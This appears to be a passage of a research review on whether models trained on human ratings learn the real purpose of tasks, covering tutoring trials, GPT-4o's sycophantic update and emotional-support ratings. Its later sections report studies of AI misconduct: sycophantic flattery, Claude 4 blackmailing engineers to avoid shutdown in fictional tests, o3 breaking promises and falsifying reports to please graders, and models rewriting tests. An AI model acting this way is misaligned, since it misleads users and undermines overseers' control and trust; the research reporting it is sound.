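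A model that had learned approved features of teaching, but not when they stop helping the pupil, would probably keep asking questions, as LearnLM did. But LearnLM's instructions in this trial were to guide pupils with questions and not to reveal the answer, so it may only have been following them. To test this, researchers would need to tell LearnLM that the pupil was about to give up and let it choose its own method.

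### Lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

In Google's largest published trial, no one checked individual messages. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. Half the classes in each year group at each school were randomly chosen to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks between October and December 2025. Their teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

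An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (p = 0.029), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's first score, which implies that pupils well below average gained little.

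Guiding questions appeared in 76.4 per cent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1 per cent, so its teaching largely matched what the reviewing experts had wanted. But the trial compared whole lessons, including the teachers' preparation and the work in pairs, with ordinary teaching. Some of the gain might have come from those arrangements, and a chatbot that gave more answers might also have produced some of it.

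Pupils' wishes may also change with experience. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for a solution fell from 25 per cent of questions in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. Pupils may have come to value understanding, or they may only have learned that this tutor rarely gives solutions.

Access to a tutor outside such lessons can have the opposite effect. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* describes a randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Among classes taking the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90 standard deviations. The trials differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to human supervision. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*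 (Langreo, 2026) summarises a Stanford review, which found that human oversight of AI tutors increases pupils' engagement but not their achievement. In one study of pupils working alone, 40 to 47 per cent never used the tutor.

### Whether approval predicts learning

No published study appears to have tested whether pupils learn most from the replies that teachers approve of. The British trial could not test this because pupils never saw the drafts that tutors rejected. In Sierra Leone, pupils shared tablets, so the researchers could not connect conversations with individual test scores. LearnLM's developers acknowledged in 2024 that they didn't know how well their rubric's results translated into learning.

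Some indirect evidence supports teachers' principles. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that AI tools reliably improve pupils' work while pupils can use them, but have mixed effects when pupils are tested without them. Tools that guide pupils through the reasoning showed more promise than general chatbots. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), another review, concludes that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that pupils have learned.

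Pupils' approval is no safer a guide to learning. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students can believe they are learning more with AI when they aren't, citing an updated review of 52 studies. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers rated AI comments on essays by learners of English, and the students could mark the same comments with a like or a dislike. Both groups were mostly positive, but the comments they favoured did not overlap significantly. The study didn't measure learning, so it cannot show which group chose better.

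In a direct test, tutors would rate two acceptable drafts, the platform would send one at random, and researchers would compare pupils' success on the next topic. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,500 chats with the preferred drafts and 1,500 with the others. This helps explain why developers train on judgements, which arrive within minutes, and measure learning outcomes only in occasional trials.

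Google's team plans to link particular tutoring moves to pupils' results in future trials. Unless the moves are randomised, those links will be hard to interpret. Tutors give more hints to struggling pupils, so hints could appear to cause failure even where they help.

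## Users' own ratings in emotional support and in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A pupil may want an answer that teaches her nothing, but her teacher knows the purpose of the question. An adult who tells a chatbot about a family quarrel has set her own goal, so she seems to be the best judge of the reply. Suppose she writes that her sister left her out of a dinner to humiliate her, and that she is about to send the whole family an angry message. Reply A says that her hurt makes sense, asks whether there could be another explanation, and suggests waiting until morning. Reply B says that her sister clearly meant to humiliate her and that she is right to speak up. If she gives B a thumbs-up, a developer can use that rating as a reward.

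### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that tended towards replies like B. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the new version noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

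OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

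A small calculation shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose the total reward is

reward = 0.7 × primary signal + 0.3 × thumbs signal

and the primary signal gives A 0.7 and B 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives A 0.5 and B 0.8. Reply A still wins, by 0.64 to 0.59. Suppose another change raises B's primary score to 0.6. Without the thumbs signal, A would still win, by 0.7 to 0.6. With both changes, B wins by 0.66 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give neither the real weights nor a description of the primary signal.

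The company observed the model's behaviour directly and knows which signals it added, but its explanation of the cause is much less certain. It called the explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to test it. It said only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

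*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives separate evidence that thumbs-up ratings can favour replies that serve people badly. In feedback from users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, conversations flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. This evidence makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but it comes from another company's product and does not show what changed GPT-4o.

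Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour looked good overall, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded, so whatever behaviour that signal had taught would tend to score well.

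Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these vague doubts because the trial users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a fault that the users' ratings missed, but OpenAI could not have learned from their comments how to fix it.

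The company then said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with a television that lacks 8K resolution, because the buyer eventually finds out, but it may help less with a quarrel. If the woman sends her angry message and her family stops inviting her to dinner, she may take this as proof that reply B was right about them, and she could still be satisfied with the reply a month later.

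### Nine things a supportive reply can do

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of a supportive reply that a single rating combines. They collected 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no added instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine dimensions. For each one, a rater first decides whether the reply shows it at all, then scores how strongly from 1 to 4. The examples below are invented replies to the woman whose sister didn't invite her.

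| Group | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that this hurt" |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment, which calms strong feelings | "You don't have to answer her tonight" |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You've worked hard to keep this family close" |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "Could she have thought you were away?" |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation, which explains a reaction in general terms | "After one slight, people often see the next as deliberate" |
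| Reframe | Moral discordance, which disputes the blame | "One missed invitation doesn't make her cruel" |
| Endorse | Moral concordance, which agrees with the blame | "What she did was wrong" |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement, which states a guess as fact | "She clearly wanted to humiliate you" |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "This is an outrageous betrayal" |

The three groups come from a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which features tend to occur together. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the 8,930 replies used in the analysis. Endorse and Soothe were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reader can't tell from a reply's warmth whether it also takes the user's side on the facts.

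Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the model did without instructions. The friend also endorsed 0.21 standard deviations more and reframed slightly less, while the therapist reframed 0.22 standard deviations more and endorsed 0.10 less. Most of the difference in endorsement between the two came from agreement about motives and blame. Emotional amplification didn't reliably differ, so the friend's replies could reinforce an accusation while sounding calm.

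### What lay and clinical raters noticed

Two raters with clinical training, recruited from a university counselling programme, independently scored 60 of the replies. Ninety-four adults in the United States scored 90 replies, including those 60. Each of these lay raters read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a language model had written the replies. In the figures below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last row uses a slightly different statistic.

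| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clinical raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the clinical average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the clinical average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The lay average and the clinical average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Individual lay raters with one another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement. The two clinical raters agreed on 30 instances of it, and a majority of the lay raters recognised 18 of these (60 per cent). Where the clinical raters found no endorsement, the lay raters also found none in 86 per cent of cases. They detected 86 per cent of the instances of soothing that the clinical raters agreed on, and 67 per cent of those of reframing.

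Chi and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' ratings tend to miss endorsement. The evidence is suggestive but thin. With 30 instances, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from 42 to 75 per cent, which includes the rate for reframing. The clinical raters also found endorsement hard to judge, and the interval for their agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The wording of the scale may have contributed, because a rater who decides that a reply endorses the user's guess must then choose a strength, and the scale describes the lowest strength as "No endorsement".

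The lay average agreed with the clinical average about as well as the clinical raters agreed with each other. This comparison favours the lay raters, because averages contain less individual error than single judgements. Still, lay and clinical raters differed most clearly in how consistently they rated soothing and reframing. On endorsement, only the two model judges agreed closely with each other (0.75), and Chi and colleagues warn that such judges may share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies.

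The participants also rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the model without instructions 2.73. After statistical adjustment, the friend led the therapist by 0.10 points, well within the 0.50-point margin the researchers had set in advance for treating the two as equivalent. A reward model trained on these ratings would be unlikely to favor the therapist's way of answering.

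People may still care about endorsement. The friend and therapist differed by only about a third of a standard deviation in how much they endorsed, and they differed in other ways too. To learn how people react to endorsement itself, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the reply the same.

The lay raters were also reading about strangers' problems. The woman in the example has an added reason to like reply B, because it confirms what she already believes about her sister. Her own rating might favor endorsement more than theirs did, which would fit the evidence from ChatGPT and Claude.ai. The study did not measure what the replies led people to feel or do, so it does not establish that endorsement harmed anyone.

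### Feelings that outsiders fail to recognise

The case for outside raters is weaker when the question is what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to submit posts they had written during the past year and mark every emotion each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and a neutral option. Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

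Agreement with the authors was poor. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both people and models. The figures below are averages across the emotions.

| Labels from | Share of the author's emotions found | Share of assigned labels the author agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| People different from the author | 24% | 36% |
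| Language models | 50% | 38% |

The models found more of the emotions without being wrong more often, and people who resembled the author did better than those who didn't. But most labels from every group were ones the author had not chosen.

Some of this disagreement may be about words, because the list has separate labels for similar emotions such as grief and sadness. The people who wrote the posts were also labelling them up to months later, and may have misremembered how they felt. The outsiders were crowd workers and models from 2023 and 2024, so trained clinicians or newer models might do better. But a clinician who sees only the text would lack the same information, because much of what a person feels never gets into a post. In preference training, that feeling is hidden context that the user has and the expert lacks.

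The clinical raters in the emotional-support study agreed closely about soothing, but they were judging what the reply did, such as naming a feeling and treating it as understandable. They could not check whether it was the right feeling, so their agreement does not show that it was. The scale gives its highest score for emotional validation to replies that identify fears the person has not put into words. If a reply tells the woman that she is really afraid of losing her sister, a clinician may find this insightful, but only she can say whether it is true.

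### Whether a rating expresses a settled view

All of this assumes that a rating expresses something the rater thinks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion while answering.

They looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests were, ratings differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs. One PRISM participant rated an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety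 systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The researchers then studied 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no view to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

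These classifications rest on the researchers' judgement. They called the ratings of greetings non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. But the ratings may have depended on the other replies shown. PRISM participants usually saw and rated several models' replies to the same prompt, so a plain greeting might get 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside three better ones. A comparison between two replies would largely avoid this problem.

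Random answers would mostly cancel out, like the random errors in Meta's click records. Suppose 40 per cent of raters have a settled view, and 90 per cent of those prefer a short reply to a longer one. If the other raters choose at random, the short reply wins 66 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks the two correctly. But if the others pick the longer reply 80 per cent of the time, the short one wins only 48 per cent and gets the lower score.

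In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Part of this link may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

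*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* gives a more favourable picture of PRISM's raters. Before using the chatbots, they said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, helpful or safe. The analysis compared these statements with the ratings that 1,396 of them later gave to 29,347 replies. Ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey had not mentioned. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to ratings, although participants had given safety an average importance of about 80 out of 100.

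Yet the participants were partly right about what they valued. Counting cautious phrases is a crude measure of safety, and people did not see replies with more of them as safer. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model behind the reply, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong in the qualities they had said they valued. Longer replies also seemed more factual to them, so people may have rated length highly partly because it gave an impression of substance.

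Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, but participants' rankings of the seven general qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. A typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes reliably. The most useful kind of personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by just 0.13 percentage points. Ratings seem to reflect some stable preferences but also depend a good deal on the occasion.

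### Dividing the questions between raters

The woman and a trained reader can each judge things about replies A and B that the other can't, and neither can answer some questions.

| Question about a reply | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| Did it recognise what she felt, and did it comfort her? | She can |
| Was it too long, or hard to take in while upset? | She can, most reliably through a specific request |
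| Did it state her guess about her sister as a fact? | A trained reader, or a model checked against several of them |
| Was the guess true? | Her sister, or someone else who was there |
| Do such replies leave people better off? | Researchers who randomly assign replies and follow up later |

She has a stake in the answer to the third question, which is the main reason someone else needs to answer it. A trained reader doesn't know the sister's motives either, but can see that the reply presents them as known. She can't answer the last question even with hindsight, because she never finds out what would have happened after the other reply.

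Combining these judgements into a single reward would recreate the problem with the thumbs signal, since enough approval can outweigh any fault. A developer could instead reject replies that state guesses as facts, then let users' ratings decide among the rest. OpenAI's new release rule is somewhat similar, because a behaviour problem can now stop a launch however much trial users like the model. But the rule applies to a whole version of the model, not to the individual replies that training rewards.

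Such a filter would also make mistakes. Chi and colleagues point out that agreement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly. If the sister had admitted over the phone that she wanted to humiliate the woman, reply B would be accurate about the motive, and reply A's search for another explanation could feel like disbelief. A trained reader who sees only the woman's message wouldn't know about the call, so the reader would need to be able to ask her for more context before rejecting reply B.

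## Tests of whether a model learned the purpose or what raters approve

Suppose a developer trains an emotional-support chatbot with a filter that rejects replies stating guesses as facts, and the chatbot stops writing such replies. It may have learned to help people think clearly about a quarrel, or only to avoid sentences the filter rejects. Its everyday replies would look the same either way, so to tell which it learned, a tester has to change the conditions and see how the chatbot responds.

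The tester can change the use, for instance by asking a model trained on summaries for court to write one for the tenant. The tester can also keep the use and change the subject matter, perhaps from an eviction to a patent, but the result would be weak evidence either way. The model might succeed without having learned the purpose, since features such as clear structure please readers of almost anything, or it might fail because it doesn't know patent law. A third option is to look for a case where the raters are wrong, as when lawyers reward paragraph numbers they haven't checked.

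### Reversing a user's past choices

Reward models trained on preference-reversal pairs respond well when someone states the context in words, but often a developer has only a user's past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tests whether reward models interpret such choices correctly. The model receives four earlier comparisons by one user, with each reply marked as chosen or rejected, and predicts which of two new replies the user would prefer. The experimenters then swap the marks on some of the earlier pairs but leave the replies unchanged.

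For the lawyer, the swap could change her four choices from summaries with paragraph numbers to summaries without them. A reward model that uses her choices should then switch from summary A to summary B. The flip rate is the share of predictions that switch, averaged over cases the model got right before the swap. The experimenters keep a swap only if the altered history fits at least one simulated user and every user it fits prefers the other new reply. A model that used the recorded choices perfectly would therefore have a flip rate of 100 per cent, and one that did not use them would have a rate of 0.

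On average, the models reversed their prediction in 14.05 per cent of the cases where the changed history called for the opposite one.

The models did use the histories in some way. On a dataset with two kinds of simulated user, a model with half a billion parameters fitted 48 per cent of its training examples without the histories and 97 per cent with them. On new examples it was right only 53 per cent of the time. The experimenters suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A reward model might similarly identify someone by her questions about evictions and ignore which summaries she preferred.

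Instructing the models to pay attention to the marks did not consistently improve the results. The flip rate rose from 6.8 to 9.0 per cent on the two-user dataset and fell from 20.8 to 8.2 per cent on one with four kinds of user. The models had at most a billion parameters and were 51 to 60 per cent accurate on new examples, so many of the correct predictions counted in the flip rate were probably lucky guesses. Larger models may use the marks better.

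The study's own method, P-TTT, had an average flip rate of 77.81 per cent. It uses each of a user's past comparisons to adjust some of the model's weights for that user, so that replies resembling the chosen one score higher and replies resembling the rejected one score lower. In a simplified version of the model, swapping all the chosen and rejected marks exactly reverses the adjustment's effect. If the reward model scores A above B by 0.3 before any adjustment and the lawyer's history adds 0.8, the gap is 1.1. The swapped history subtracts 0.8 instead, so the gap becomes -0.5 and the prediction flips. If her history had added only 0.2, the swap would have changed the gap from 0.5 to 0.1, and A would still lead.

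The high flip rate thus follows partly from the method's design. The adjustments also raised accuracy on replies the user had not judged, to between 61 and 75 per cent. But a reward model can pass this test by registering that someone likes paragraph numbers, without representing a court at all. To test whether the model learned the purpose, the experimenters would have to keep the lawyer's past choices the same and tell the model that her next summary is for the tenant.

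### Moving to another subject

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. They did the same with engineering and cooking questions, and with requests about cybercrime and requests about violence and physical harm. The language model GPT-5-nano compared each summary, and each answer to an engineering or cooking question, with one written by a person. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's output.

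These are the win rates for summaries by Llama-3.1-8B. The three preference-trained versions began by imitating Reddit summaries.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation on Reddit comparisons | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Proximal policy optimisation on Reddit comparisons | 44.3% | 59.7% | -15.4 |
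| Group relative policy optimisation on Reddit comparisons | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Imitation of a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |

Karouzos and colleagues tried two other methods that learn from a fixed set of judgements. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation and preference training in one step, had a gap of 25.7 points. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, had a gap of 38.0 points without imitation training first. They conclude that fixed judgements make models specialise too much in the original material. Proximal and group relative policy optimisation score outputs that the model writes during training, which may prevent this.

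On news, however, direct preference optimisation and the two reinforcement-learning methods finished within two points of one another, so their gaps between Reddit and news differ almost entirely because of their Reddit results. All three also beat imitation on news by at least 22 points, although their training included no comparisons of news summaries. Training on the Reddit comparisons evidently helped on news too. The models may have learned more about what a reader needs from a summary, or they may have learned general features that GPT-5-nano rates highly. The gap is hard to interpret because the human summaries used as the baseline also differed between the two settings.

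The smaller model did best on news when it was trained to imitate a larger model's summaries of news articles. When it imitated the larger model's Reddit summaries instead, its win rate on news was only 44.2 per cent, so the subject of the examples mattered more than who wrote them. Training on a tenth of the news examples worked as well as training on all of them.

This training also passed on the larger model's habits. In a variant that added direct preference optimisation, summaries of a food article, a travel article and a football article all began "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way. The template appeared in about 10 per cent of the summaries from this kind of training, close to the larger model's rate, and in about 0.2 per cent of summaries written by people. The judge did not mark summaries down for using it, so a model can score well on a new subject by learning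 a new set of approved features.

On cooking questions, models trained on engineering answers did about as well as they had on engineering. But when one person asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the bird, and whether something else would do, the engineering-trained model mostly explained that the vegetables soak up fat that could otherwise smoke or start a fire. The ordinary judge rated such answers as helpful, so Karouzos and colleagues tried a judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooking. With this judge, the win rate of a model trained only on engineering, using direct preference optimisation, fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent, while that of a model trained on the larger model's cooking answers rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent.

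The researchers take this as evidence of real adaptation to cooking. But a model trained to imitate people's cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, nearly as much as the engineering-trained one, so the stricter judge's scores may have reflected something besides knowledge of what cooks need.

The safety test shows that a small gap between scores on trained and untrained topics can mislead. Its score is the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation system does not flag as unsafe. After group relative policy optimisation on cybercrime comparisons, Llama scored 43.9 per cent on cybercrime and 39.5 per cent on violence, up from 38.4 and 32.9 per cent. The scores were close because the model had learned little about refusing either kind of request. The raters had recorded only which of two replies was safer, and both may have been dangerous.

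KTO did better with the other model, OLMo-3-7B, scoring 74.5 per cent on cybercrime and 76.5 per cent on violence. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that its labels helped, because they mark each reply as desirable or undesirable instead of only ranking it against another. Caution about cybercrime seems to have carried over fully to violence. But a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent, so the test can't show whether a model understands harm or just tends to refuse.

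*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes problems after a similar change of setting in a released model, Claude 4, which Anthropic had trained to be harmless almost entirely through chat. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent with software tools, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this largely to gaps in the safety training. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat training substantially reduced such behaviour, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, so what the model had learned from raters in chat depended on how the task looked.

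### When the grader is wrong

The clearest evidence comes from cases in which pleasing the raters and serving the output's purpose require different outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer. The models then generalised to behave in the ways they believed reward models prefer.

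Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences. If both copies then write in the style their graders supposedly reward, their beliefs about the graders have guided their behaviour.

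The documents have to describe a grader that rewards a style users don't want. If a model learns only that graders reward a style, it may reasonably infer that users want it too, just as a model that learns what lawyers reward has good reason to think that courts need it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. One measured style was the use of list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The version trained to please the grader used them at rates that differed by 81 percentage points depending on whether the grader or the users supposedly favoured them. The method identified the intended favourite in most tests, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

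These versions prove that beliefs about a grader can guide a model's behaviour, including on tasks outside its training. They can't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately gave them this tendency. The same limit applies to the experiment by Marks and colleagues, who supplied the beliefs.

OpenAI's o3 provides better evidence on that question because it wasn't deliberately trained to please graders. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of the model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the work. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

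| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The researchers often compare odds instead of percentages, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1-p):

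Early version: (0.40/0.60)/(0.24/0.76) = about 2

Late version: (0.87/0.13)/(0.09/0.91) = about 68

Swapping what the model believed the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model valued honesty. The early and late versions also differed in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

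Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preference. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b by rewarding code that passed automatic tests, and the model learned to rewrite the tests. On list comprehensions, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points after such training and 2 before. The invented documents did not mention rewriting tests, so what the models learned apparently extended beyond that behaviour.

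The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The model's rewards in that run came from automated grading, so it is uncertain whether preference training on comparisons by lawyers, who know what a summary is for, would produce the same sensitivity.

### Whether any behaviour can tell the difference

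A sceptic can object that no test of behaviour can distinguish a model that serves a purpose from one that accurately predicts approval. Whoever designs a test has to know the right answer, so at least one person always approves of it. Suppose the summary model leaves a gap where the lawyers would have accepted an invented paragraph number. It may be serving the lawyer, or it may have predicted that this tester checks references.

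Some models do reason in this way. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, one model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that users preferred. Both gave the answer a tester would hope for, and at least the first did so to gain approval.

The objection is correct whenever the raters approve of what serves the use, because serving the use and pleasing the raters then earn the same reward, and the training itself cannot favour either aim. But the two aims require different outputs when the raters make a mistake, or when the use changes and the model's idea of what pleases the raters does not. Højmark and colleagues put the conflict into the model's beliefs instead of the prompt so that the model would have less reason to suspect a test. They accept that more capable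 models might notice the planted beliefs and hide their preferences.

If a rater knew everything about the use and never erred, a model that perfectly predicted this rater's approval would behave exactly like one that served the use, whatever anyone changed. The lawyer would then have no practical reason to care which model she had. The difference matters to her only where real raters fall short, and a tester can look for it there if somebody has noticed the shortcoming. If every lawyer and tester wrongly believed that judges like long summaries, no one would know to construct a case that reveals the difference.

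Evidence from inside the model can help, because it doesn't depend on catching the model in an error. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, monitoring the network's internal activity revealed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal representations that differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When they steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

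The steering result is the more informative of these, since a model could represent a grader without using the representation. But reward may fall either because the model stopped tailoring its work to the grader or because the intervention made it worse at the task. A model that learned the purpose of its work might also represent its grader, just as a lawyer who serves her clients well may also keep track of how her firm reviews her.

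### Teaching the reasons

When examples of a preference don't show the reason for it, a developer can try to teach the reason separately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with preferences about cheese. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Because the two copies had learned different reasons for the same choices, the first went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

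Including reasons in the training examples also reduced the kind of misconduct that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act unethically in situations much like those in the test. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples by the scores of Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well, probably because those scores were unreliable for such situations. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

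A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma, did equally well. The gain may not come from the reasons alone, though. In the last step of making that set, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, which may have improved the advice in several ways at once. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

Li and colleagues took five rules and added either the reasons behind them or a similar length of more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the reasons were better at preventing one fault, reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. One Qwen model did this in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons.

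Such training can fail when later examples contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading ships. Before learning the task, some models were trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on as many tokens about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

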